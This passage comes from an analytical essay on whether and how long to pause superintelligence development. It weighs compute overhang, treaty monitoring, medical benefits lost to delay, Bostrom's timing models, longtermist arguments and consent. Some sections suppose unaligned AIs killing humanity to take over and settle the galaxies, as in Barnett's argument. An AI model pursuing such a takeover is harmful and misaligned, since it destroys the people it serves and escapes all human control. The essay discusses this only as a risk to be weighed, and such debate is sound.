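A pause on training doesn't necessarily stop companies from buying chips or finding better algorithms. Computing power could accumulate during the pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, a problem known as compute overhang. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, and that society would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, superintelligence could eventually run on consumer hardware, and no government could control it.

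In Gan's calculation of the pause that teaches nothing, the overhang lowers the risk because the lab gets through the dangerous stages faster. This assumes that a given step in capability is equally dangerous however quickly the lab takes it. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the overhang could raise the risk.

The learn-then-replay policy avoids the jump by keeping development at its original pace after the pause and using the extra chips for safety. A ban could do something similar by limiting how fast developers may resume. Without such a limit, a company would have a strong incentive to use all its accumulated chips at once. The overhang might also be smaller than Gan assumes, since a ban on frontier training would cut orders for new chips. A treaty that restricted the chips themselves would shrink it further.

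### Who would have to pause?

A company that paused for a year would probably lose its lead. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead for extra safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up and is less likely to become permanent. But he puts current leads at a few months, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than one month available for this. Bostrom's multiphase model recommends a pause of 1.3 years in many cases, so "slow to berth" would usually require a law or an agreement with competitors.

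A country might have more room to pause alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do.

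Those two points are a surprisingly small benefit from an international agreement. The larger benefit is that both countries could pause for longer without either falling behind. A two-year pause by both lowers the risk to 7%, and a three-year pause lowers it to 2.3%.

These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, the other country finishes its own, with safety research that advances only half as fast, and the risk after a two-year pause is 79%. In this model, the risk therefore depends far more on whether a safe superintelligence could protect the world from an unsafe one than on who pauses first.

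A long agreement also gets harder to enforce because computing power keeps growing. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. After two years of compliance it would need less than six, so inspectors would have to detect cheating much sooner. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive for voluntary cooperation after about 19 months. Cooperation lasts about 25 months if both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it, and about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

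Gan assumed how much each country values winning and surviving, so the dates are only illustrative. But under these assumptions, even the longest pause is well short of the five years in the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China, unless they also slow the growth of computing power or find much cheaper ways to monitor each other.

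## Could the benefits be had without superintelligence?

A ban causes a patient's death only if nothing else would have saved that patient, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that something else could. They see the choice as between rushing, which kills the sick along with everyone else, and taking the time to do the job properly. Meanwhile, ordinary biomedical research can continue, and narrow AI (AI built for one domain) can speed it up. People who would die before the cures arrived could pay a company to preserve their brains until someone can revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that sick and dying people very likely have a better chance of survival if humanity holds off on building superintelligence.

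The point about rushing does little to persuade someone who puts the risk of doom at 10% or 20%, and Bostrom's timing models already allow for waiting. So for anyone less certain of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares, a lot depends on how much of the benefits other routes can provide.

### Only the difference counts

The middle estimate of 15 million lives lost per year of delay compares superintelligence's treatments with today's medicine. It should compare them with the medicine people would have at the same date under a ban. If that medicine provided a quarter of the benefit, the loss would fall to about 11 million lives. If it provided half, the loss would fall to under 8 million.

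Other ways of finding the same treatments could also limit the total number of deaths from a long ban. Suppose ordinary research would find them 20 years later than superintelligence. In the middle case, a 20-year ban would then lead to about 300 million additional deaths, and a permanent ban would lead to no more than that. If the treatments arrived gradually over the 20 years, the total would be about half as large. This limit doesn't apply if human researchers would never learn to stop ageing.

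Ordinary medicine has a good record. According to the Global Burden of Disease study, the world's age-adjusted death rate fell by about 67% between 1950 and 2023, or around 1.5% a year. At that pace, it would fall another 14% in ten years and halve in about 45. However, much of the past fall came from preventing child deaths, and countries where few children now die can't repeat that gain.

Yudkowsky and Soares point to gene therapy and cancer vaccines as approaches that researchers have barely begun to use. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease using a gene-editing drug that researchers had designed for him alone in about six months. In a mid-stage trial of 157 people with high-risk melanoma, adding a personalised mRNA vaccine to standard immunotherapy roughly halved the risk of recurrence or death over three years. Neither result shows that researchers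 are close to preventing dementia or slowing ageing, where superintelligence would add most.

### Narrow AI in biology

The best example of useful narrow AI is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It can't hold a conversation or make the plans a takeover would require. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but by 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

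But a drug designer also needs to know which protein to target and whether blocking it will help a patient, and a protein's shape doesn't show either.

AI-designed drugs show a similar limit. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, had succeeded. That is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, only four of ten succeeded, which is about normal. The numbers are small, but like the stories of rentosertib and REC-994, they suggest that AI has helped more with making good molecules than with understanding disease.

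Defenders of superintelligence can reasonably object that narrow tools depend on human scientists to choose the questions. Amodei thinks a shortage of exceptional scientists holds biology back. If he is right, better tools would speed up existing researchers but leave the shortage in place. However, cures found with either kind of AI would have to go through clinical trials, so the gap between the two would be smaller in cures delivered than in ideas, at least at first.

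### What the models of late 2026 could already do

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is better evidence of how much medicine could gain without superintelligence. It simulates a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and revise their diagnosis as results come in. Most earlier medical AI received all the information at once, as Lapid (2026) explains in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*.

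Microsoft tested the system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on more typical emergency cases, and published the results in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores:

| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
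| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

A cheaper version scored 81% on the hard cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the physicians, who were generalists working alone. A hospital would normally send such puzzling cases to specialists. The cases were also simulations, so the study can't show whether patients would live longer. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Still, Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated in 2023 that misdiagnosis kills about 371,000 Americans a year, and even if that is several times too high, better diagnosis could save a lot of people.

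However, MAI-DxO runs on general-purpose models, so it is not really narrow AI. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of its improvement came from those models, and that it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A ban that had stopped general AI in 2023 would have prevented most of this progress, but one that starts now and leaves existing models running would keep it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If medicine takes many years to absorb new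 tools, most of the benefits of late-2026 models are still to come.

Slow adoption could also reduce the benefits lost to a ban, but only if the date of adoption doesn't depend on the date of invention. Suppose hospitals won't be ready to rely on AI doctors until 2040. Patients will get them in 2040 whether they are invented in 2030 or 2032, so they lose nothing from the two-year delay. Kapoor and colleagues want to speed up the slow steps in adoption, for instance by making drug testing more efficient. If they succeeded, existing AI would do more good, but a delay in better AI would also matter more.

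Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap in AI performance between tasks where a computer can easily check the answer and open-ended ones such as research. In one of their evaluations, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This suggests that today's AI could help most by delivering medicine that already works. That would be worth a great deal in poor countries, although a correct diagnosis does little for patients whose clinics have no drugs.

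### Would a strict ban spare the useful tools?

Scher and colleagues propose limiting training to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>, more than 300 times less. Sixteen H100 chips, few enough to stay below the draft treaty's threshold for oversight, could do that in about a week. But ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so it would have needed an exemption from a flat limit.

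Restrictions on research could do more harm than limits on computing. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into better AI algorithms. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, a technique that became popular through work on machine translation, and AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, a method best known from image generators. If a ban had stopped research on general methods, AlphaFold's developers would have had fewer techniques to draw on.

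Yudkowsky and Soares recommend speeding up narrow AI while avoiding anything that could bring superintelligence "even incrementally closer". These aims conflict more than Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, because the algorithms that improve narrow AI often bring superintelligence closer too. A regulator could exempt models trained only on biological data, though some of those might help people design pathogens. A wider ban would restrict more narrow AI, so its supporters could rely less on narrow AI to make up for the delayed benefits of superintelligence.

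### Preserving the dying

Neither ordinary research nor narrow AI is likely to help someone with a year to live. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such a person is better off under a ban, it is mostly because of brain preservation.

Robert Ettinger, who popularised freezing the dead in the 1960s, thought it might become standard care within five years, according to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, but it remained rare. Wait But Why's *Why Cryonics Makes Sense* (2016) counted about 150 people in storage at each of two American organisations, and roughly 1,500 living members. About 300 people die worldwide every two and a half minutes. One organisation charged $200,000 to store a whole body and $80,000 for a brain.

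The technique has improved since. The American company Nectome pumps chemicals through the brain to fix its structure before cooling it. Future Timeline (2026) reports that this preserved the neurons and synapses of pigs in fine detail. The company's own essay, *Less Dead*, says the method keeps enough detail to preserve long-term memories, according to current neuroscience.

Timing seriously limits who could use the procedure. In the pig experiments, it had to start within about 14 minutes of death, and cells had clearly broken down when it started nearer 18 minutes, according to Hoodline's *portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026). Nectome therefore plans to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon, where doctors can legally help them die at a chosen time. Someone who dies suddenly at home would usually not be reached in time.

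No one has revived a mammal after this procedure. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* says that chemical fixation rules out biological revival, so the hope is that someone will eventually scan the brain and run it as a computer simulation. Nobody knows whether the preserved structure contains everything that makes up a person, or whether the simulation would be the same person. In 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote about an earlier version of the plan in *time traveling refugees*, saying that Nectome had no clue how to bring the brains back.

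Yudkowsky and Soares answer some of this scepticism by arguing that an AI powerful enough to offer immortality could almost surely restore a person from a well-preserved brain. Someone who expects superintelligence to abolish ageing can't easily dismiss revival as too difficult. But even a superintelligence can't recover information that the preservation procedure destroyed.

For a dying patient, preservation might still offer the better chance of survival. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the preserved brain holds enough information, a 50% chance that someone learns to revive it, and a 50% chance that the storage lasts and someone chooses to carry out the revival. The patient's chance is then about 12%. If a launch has an 80% chance of going well but only a 10% chance of producing a cure in time, rushing gives the same patient an 8% chance. These numbers are invented, and a younger patient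 who could wait ten years for the cure would benefit much more from a successful launch.

Brain preservation, though, is far from ready for use on millions of people. At $80,000 each, preserving the 63 million people who die in a year would cost about $5 trillion, or 4% of world output. Mass production might lower the price, but it wouldn't get trained teams to most deathbeds within 14 minutes.

### Making people smarter

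Yudkowsky and Soares also favour human cognitive enhancement, so that more capable researchers could work on building superintelligence safely. Existing methods are weak. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score out of ten would raise the child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that five generations of embryo selection in the laboratory might raise IQ by up to 65 points, but this would require making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which remains experimental.

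The children would also have to grow up, so if the first were born in 2030, they would start serious research around 2055. In the middle case, twenty-five years of delay would mean about 380 million lives lost, before subtracting those that other routes saved. Enhancement could still be worthwhile if it made a launch far safer. Brilliant scientists would presumably improve medicine too, but enhancement would not help people who are old or ill now.

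### How falling death rates change the best wait

Better medicine during a ban would also lengthen the best pause. In his multiphase model, Bostrom tests an extreme case where the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI exists, the same level he expects after a successful launch. The table shows the best pause if AGI arrives now and the risk falls by 5% a year in the middle phase of research.

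| Risk when AGI arrives | Bostrom's usual death rate, 3% discounting | Death rate falls, 3% discounting | Death rate falls, 1.5% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

At a 20% initial risk and 3% discounting, the wait stays the same, because the easy safety gains end after 1.3 years and people are impatient for the better life that a successful launch would bring. Once hardly anyone is dying, that impatience is the main reason not to wait, so lowering the discount rate makes a large difference. At a 50% initial risk, the longer waits reduce the risk at launch from about 26% to 20% and then to 17%.

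Ordinary research and narrow AI won't achieve such a fall any time soon, so smaller improvements are more relevant. The next table, which is not in Bostrom's paper, returns to the basic model with realistic death rates for each age group. It assumes a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Death rates at each age during the wait | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Stay the same | 9 years |
| Fall by 1.5% a year, as since 1950 | 10 years |
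| Fall by 3% a year | 12 years |
| Halve immediately | 14 years |
| Fall immediately to 1 in 1,400 | Never launch |

Medical progress at its historical pace adds only about a year to the best wait, and twice that pace adds about three. The last row is "never" because the basic model counts only length of life, which superintelligence could not extend any further in that case.

Bostrom points out that an expected medical breakthrough could justify a longer wait for superintelligence even before the breakthrough arrives. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch and face about the same risk of dying as they now face over 9.5 years (five ordinary years plus a tenth of the other 45).

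He doubts that AI close to AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need trials and time to roll out, and he thinks dangerous uses of that AI are more likely to raise them. He finds medical breakthroughs more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. A long ban could delay AGI that long, but people already in their seventies would have to survive the ban's early years with little more than today's medicine.

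## Does counting future generations reverse the answer?

Bostrom's timing models count only the years of life of people now alive. Counting everyone who might live later can reverse the results. A ten-year ban that lowers the chance of extinction from 2% to 1% would save, on average, 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, but about 150 million would die because of the delay, on the middle estimate. Someone who counts only existing people should therefore reject the ban, but someone who also counts future generations should probably favor it strongly.

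### The argument from astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts by estimating how many possible lives are lost while humanity stays on Earth. He supposes that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and reasons as follows:

- The supercluster has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars.
- Computers built around a star could use its energy to perform about 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second.
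- Simulating a human mind takes about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, so the supercluster could support 10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once.
- If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay loses 10<sup>38</sup> lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> a second.

Bostrom also gives a lower figure for people who doubt that a simulation could be a person. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star, a second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives.

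This looks like an overwhelming argument for haste, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. A delay loses a few years of that future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last *T* years, a delay of *D* years loses a share *D*/*T* of its value. Lowering the risk of extinction by Δ*p* gains a share Δ*p*. The two are equal when

*D* = Δ*p* × *T*

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion and Δ*p* is one percentage point, *D* is 10 million years.

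The answer depends on how long the future would last, not on the number of lives per second, which multiplies the gain and the loss equally.

| Length of the future | Longest delay worth accepting to cut the risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years |

So the argument works without space travel or simulated minds, but only if people care about the distant future nearly as much as the present. At a discount rate of 1% a year, even an endless future is worth only 100 undiscounted years, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a one-year delay. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because they think happiness matters just as much if it comes later.

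In a 2013 paper that Haggstrom quotes, Bostrom estimated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. He assumed that a billion people would live on Earth at any time for a billion years, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. By this estimate, lowering the risk by less than two millionths of a percentage point would make up for the 150 million lives lost to the ten-year ban. Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took this kind of claim literally. He now says the same about Bostrom's 2026 paper, which leans against a ban.

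### What delay still costs on the impersonal view

If the future would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it. But if there is a 0.1% chance each year that something other than superintelligence wipes humanity out, the same delay also loses a thousandth of the future in expectation, which is a million times as much. On the impersonal view, the deaths and lost growth therefore hardly matter compared with whether the ban raises or lowers the chance that humanity survives and eventually gets the benefits.

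That chance depends on the launch risk, on background dangers such as engineered pandemics, and on whether a temporary ban might become permanent. If a 20% launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1%, the best wait is about nine years for people now alive but 29 years for humanity's survival. If research is much slower and the background hazard somewhat higher, an immediate launch can be best even on the impersonal view.

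Counting future generations usually lengthens the best wait, often by a lot, but it doesn't support every ban. A ban that cut the risk from AI by one percentage point but added two points to the chance of never building superintelligence could be very bad for future generations if they needed superintelligence to flourish.

### Why count only people who already exist?

Bostrom's 2026 paper departs less from his earlier view than it appears to. *Astronomical Waste* already argues, in its last part, that a utilitarian who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because space colonization would not benefit them if it came after they had all died. Bostrom argued that it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs within current lifetimes below about 1%. The 2026 paper works out in detail the case where only existing people count, and he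 says the impersonal analysis he postponed "might never get done".

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the person-affecting view is right. Elliott Thornley explains its appeal in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. Declining to create someone who would have had a good life leaves no existing person worse off, so it looks like a "victimless crime". The view also avoids some unwelcome demands of its rival, which can require enormous sacrifices for a tiny reduction in extinction risk.

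On the other side, those future lives could contain everything that makes present lives worth living. *Against Person-Affecting Views* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, describes a hypothetical world where everyone has been sterilised. Most people are unhappy about it, but life goes on until the last of them dies. On a strict person-affecting view, the only thing wrong with this world is that its people are sad or worse off, and a drug that cheered them up would largely fix the problem.

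The non-identity problem is a further difficulty. Major policies affect who meets whom and when people have children, and therefore which people are born. If a government's choices made the world of 2200 miserable, the people living then could not complain that different choices would have made them better off, because they would not have existed. A view that implies there was nothing wrong with those choices seems incomplete.

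Bostrom didn't try to settle these questions in 2026, and many of the comments under his paper were about whether he should have.

### The dispute with Habryka and Kulveit

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where Bostrom posted the paper, argued that the choice of ethical view already determines the result. He reasoned that if humanity may gamble any amount on immortality for the present generation, and only AI can provide it, then humanity should gamble on AI. He added that earlier generations who followed the same reasoning would have staked everything on very slim chances of living forever, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

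Habryka is right about the danger, though he overstates how slim the chances could be. Under Bostrom's 97% cut-off, people should refuse a gamble with less than about a 3% chance of success, but they should accept one at 4%. If medieval Europeans had had such an option and had followed the model, there is a 96% chance that nobody would be alive today. (If success meant literally endless life, any chance at all would do.)

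Habryka is only partly right that counting only existing people settles the result. People who make that assumption can still favour anything from an immediate launch to a wait of several decades, depending on today's risk and how fast it falls. The assumption does imply that a large risk of extinction can be worth taking for the sake of longer lives, and Habryka thinks the paper should have defended that claim much more openly. Bostrom replied that the phrase "Existing People" is already in the title. Habryka answered that existing people care about the future, so considering their interests doesn't mean ignoring everyone else's.

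The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point. Ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. A calculation that counts only the length and quality of their own lives leaves out these preferences, even though people alive now hold them.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since the old want their grandchildren to be safe and the young want their grandparents to live to see the cures. This seems reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which he said belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

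Bostrom's basic model can include that wish without counting future people. In the table below, which is not in his paper, people are assumed to value humanity's survival as much as a certain number of extra years of their own life. The table uses realistic death rates and a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| What humanity's survival is worth to each person | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 years |
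| 40 years of life | 9 years |
| 1,400 years | 14 years |
| 14,000 years | 29 years |

Someone who valued humanity's survival as much as the 40 years left in an ordinary life would wait only two or three months longer. In the model, anyone who survives a successful launch gets 1,400 years of life, so another 40 years' worth of value changes little. The preference matters more if people discount their own distant years. At a 3% discount rate, it raises the best wait from 11 years to about 15.

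The reader who found that an 11-year wait would reduce people's life expectancy by only a tenth was treating that loss as a sacrifice for future generations. Waiting 11 years instead of Bostrom's eight months would lower the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Accepting the same loss of life expectancy delayed every launch date in Bostrom's basic table by at least four years. The calculation shows how much a fairly modest sacrifice could improve safety, but not whether people would choose to make it.

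### How much weight should future people get?

Bostrom's main defence was that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He said it could be part of a more plausible ethical view, or a caucus in a "moral parliament". A moral parliament is a way of acting under moral uncertainty in which each ethical theory gets seats in proportion to how likely it is to be right, and the theories' delegates bargain over what to do.

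He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on services for current voters than on preventing climate change, and they leave large debts to later generations. Habryka replied that governments write climate rules with the coming decades in mind and plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. He accepted that governments don't treat future people as equals, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive stays happy.

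Both seem right about governments, which suggests giving future people some weight, but much less than people alive today. Yet if lives are simply added up, even a tiny weight can let future people dominate the total. Suppose Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives and each counts for only a millionth as much as a life today. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth another 100 million present lives, on top of the 82 million saved directly. On the middle estimate, the longest delay worth accepting for that reduction rises from about five and a half years to 12.

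If future lives count fully, they outweigh everything else. A commenter who supported Bostrom's paper objected that this turns billions of living people into a rounding error, and called it a "ghastly moral stance". A moral parliament avoids the problem because the theory that counts 10<sup>16</sup> future lives still gets only its share of the seats. But the result then depends on how many seats each theory gets and how the delegates bargain, and no one has worked this out for the timing of superintelligence. Delegates for future generations would care about little besides lowering the launch risk, so they would probably bargain hard for that and concede almost everything else.

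### What if AIs inherited the future?

The argument from astronomical waste assumes that extinction would end everything of value. That might well be true if an asteroid killed everyone, but AIs that killed everyone would survive and could settle the galaxies themselves. Matthew Barnett, the Mechanize co-founder, argues that this undermines the usual longtermist case for delay.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an April 2024 post by Barnett, compares three moral aims: filling the cosmos with happy beings, preserving the human species, and improving the lives of people who exist now or will soon. The first gives no special place to humans. If AIs were conscious, or had preferences that could be satisfied or frustrated, a utilitarian should count them too, even if they wanted different things from people. The third aim leads back to weighing deaths from delay against deaths from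 AI. Barnett concludes that a long delay is clearly good only if one holds the second aim and values the human species for its own sake.

The value of an AI civilisation would weaken the longtermist case only if it were almost exactly as great as that of a human one, or greater. If an AI civilisation were worth 90% as much, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point would save a tenth of what it would save if an AI civilisation were worth nothing. That would still justify a delay of a million years. At 99%, it would justify a delay of 100,000 years.

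Barnett answers that nobody has good evidence that the value would be lower. Few humans are utilitarians, and AIs might care more about others' welfare than people do, or support more conscious experience with the same energy. If so, a strict utilitarian would have to welcome humanity's replacement. Many people would see this as a reason to give up strict utilitarianism, and Barnett says the replacement would be terrible for the people who died.

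But if people are this uncertain about the value of an AI civilisation, a longtermist has a good reason to wait. Handing over the future would be very hard to undo, and apart from the background dangers, each year spent learning more about AI minds loses only a billionth of the future's value. Barnett's argument supports moving quickly only if those dangers are large or if people could learn little by waiting.

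Critics also doubt that the value would be equal. One reason is that AIs could pursue goals very effectively without being conscious. A galaxy full of such AIs might be worth nothing to a utilitarian who cares about experience. Barnett expects economic pressure to produce AIs with complex preferences, but it is disputed whether preferences without feelings matter morally. Bostrom's 2026 paper doesn't address this because it leaves out "arcane" questions, among which he includes digital minds.

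Another reason is values. In the comments under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, one critic argued that nearly all the value in the future will come from someone deliberately trying to create it, and very little as a by-product of economic activity. If so, the value of the future depends mostly on whether those in control want to do good. Some humans do, but nobody knows what unaligned AIs would want. Barnett replied that people don't know the values of future human generations either, and that every generation eventually gets replaced. His critics answered that children inherit their parents' genes and grow up in their culture. AIs might inherit some of that culture by learning from human writing, but this is a weaker link.

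There is also a problem with the case he describes, because killing eight billion people to take over would be evidence about the AIs' values. An AI that cared about the welfare of conscious beings would presumably try to avoid it. Even if the average AI would be as good a successor as humanity, the ones that killed everyone would probably be worse than average.

Finally, the people killed have a moral claim that doesn't depend on what comes after them. Most people think it is wrong to murder someone even if an equally happy person takes their place. Barnett accepts that these deaths would be a disaster, but says that deaths from disease during a delay count too. If he is right about everything else, the decision again depends on the person-affecting calculation.

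### What do people think about extinction?

Supporters of both views appeal to what ordinary people care about, and psychologists have some evidence on this. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British and American participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most agreed that extinction was the worst, but in the basic version only about 23% said the difference between 80% and 100% dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

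A defender of Bostrom's paper cited this study as evidence that people don't find extinction uniquely bad. But the first difference in the study's question, between no deaths and 80% dying, involves four times as many deaths as the second, between 80% and 100%. Someone could value future generations as much as the lives of 60% of the present population, nearly five billion people, and still choose the first. So the answers count against the astronomical weight in Bostrom's 2003 argument, but they are compatible with giving future generations substantial weight. If people valued future generations that highly, the reduction in risk needed to justify a one-year delay would fall from about 0.2 percentage points to 0.1 on the middle estimate.

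The answers also changed a lot with the wording. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, about 47% found extinction uniquely bad. This gives some support to Habryka's prediction that practically any politician would call universal infertility extremely bad, although about half the participants still chose the other difference. When the researchers told participants that survivors would go on to build a utopia, roughly three-quarters found extinction uniquely bad. This is a problem for anyone who promotes superintelligence by promising a wonderful future, because the promise seems to make people more worried about losing it.

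Later studies also suggest that most people fall between the two views. In nine experiments published in 2022, Caviola and colleagues found that participants thought it good to create new happy people, which a strict person-affecting view denies. In 2023, Coleman and colleagues surveyed Americans and Chinese people about human extinction. The median American put the chance of it this century at 5%, and participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing it. But they said the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention should become the highest priority.

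None of these studies asked people to weigh a risk of extinction against longer lives for themselves and their families, which is the choice Bostrom describes. Barnett suspects most people would prefer a century of happy life followed by extinction to two years of misery followed by a new human population. He is probably right, but the present generation does far better in the first case, so that preference would show only that people care a great deal about their own lives. A more useful survey question would be what chance of human extinction people would accept in return for an extra 50 years of healthy life.

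## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

A patient who agrees to dangerous heart surgery risks only her own life. She can refuse, and if the operation succeeds, she gets the extra years herself. Someone who launches superintelligence risks about eight billion lives, including those of people who object and cannot opt out.

The people who bear the risk might not be the ones who benefit. A reader of Bostrom's paper asked why he assumes everyone would live longer. Suppose only a tenth of people got 1,400 years and the rest kept their ordinary 40. A successful launch would then give people an average of 176 years, so under Bostrom's simplest model, launching would be worthwhile at any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten would face that risk and gain nothing.

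### Asking for consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025), the statistician who later criticised Bostrom's paper, imagines a taxi driver who asks passengers for permission to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. Häggström complains that AI companies, unlike the driver, have asked almost nobody.

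The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent for taking a risk on everyone's behalf without asking them. Before the test, physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it almost certainly wouldn't but recommended more work on the question, and the test went ahead anyway.

Häggström doesn't think the medical rule of informed consent can simply be extended to the whole world. If everyone had a veto, one person could block any project that affected many people, and most technological progress would stop. If a majority could overrule the rest, the minority would not have consented. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he says anyone should ask for at least the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". He finds it shockingly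 elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

People would also need to know the total risk they were accepting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for the benefits of AI. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

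Jan Kulveit also objected that the surgery comparison gives the patient no say. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but an analysis of the trade-offs can help her make it. Similarly, one can work out how a launch would affect different people no matter who decides. He expects the actual decision won't come from the most legitimate process, so he thinks the main question is how people should try to influence it.

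This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström. A surgeon who has calculated that an operation is worthwhile still needs the patient's permission. Likewise, someone still has to ask people whether they accept the risk of superintelligence, even if good odds give them a reason to say yes.

It is hard to see how anyone could ask everyone in the world for consent. There is no global election, around two billion people are children, and many adults can't vote freely in their own countries. An agreement among most governments might be the closest practical substitute.

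A ban also imposes a delay on people without their agreement. Nobody has asked dying patients whether they would accept it, and a majority might outvote them. Still, there is a reason to require broader consent for launching superintelligence than for banning it, because a legislature can repeal a ban but extinction is permanent. Repeal would nevertheless come too late for anyone who had died in the meantime.

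### Old and young, poor and rich

The table shows how the choice looks to people of different ages who care only about their own survival. The two middle columns compare an immediate launch with no launch, using rounded worldwide life expectancies. The last column repeats the best waiting times for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Age | Ordinary years left | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 1,400 years | Best wait |
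|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55 | 27% | 96% | 23 years |
| 50 | 30 | 40% | 98% | 9 years |
| 70 | 14 | 59% | 99% | 5 months |

If superintelligence could stop ageing, people of all ages would have an interest in launching it eventually and would disagree mainly about when. Suppose waiting nine years made the launch safer. A 20-year-old's chance of living through a successful launch would rise from 80% to about 91%, but a 70-year-old's would fall from 80% to about 65%, because about three in ten people of that age would die first.

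About three-quarters of the world's people are under 50. If everyone voted only in their own interest in this case, most would choose to wait longer than nine years, and many old people would die as a result. Häggström's majority could therefore consent to a policy that is very bad for the people with the fewest years left.

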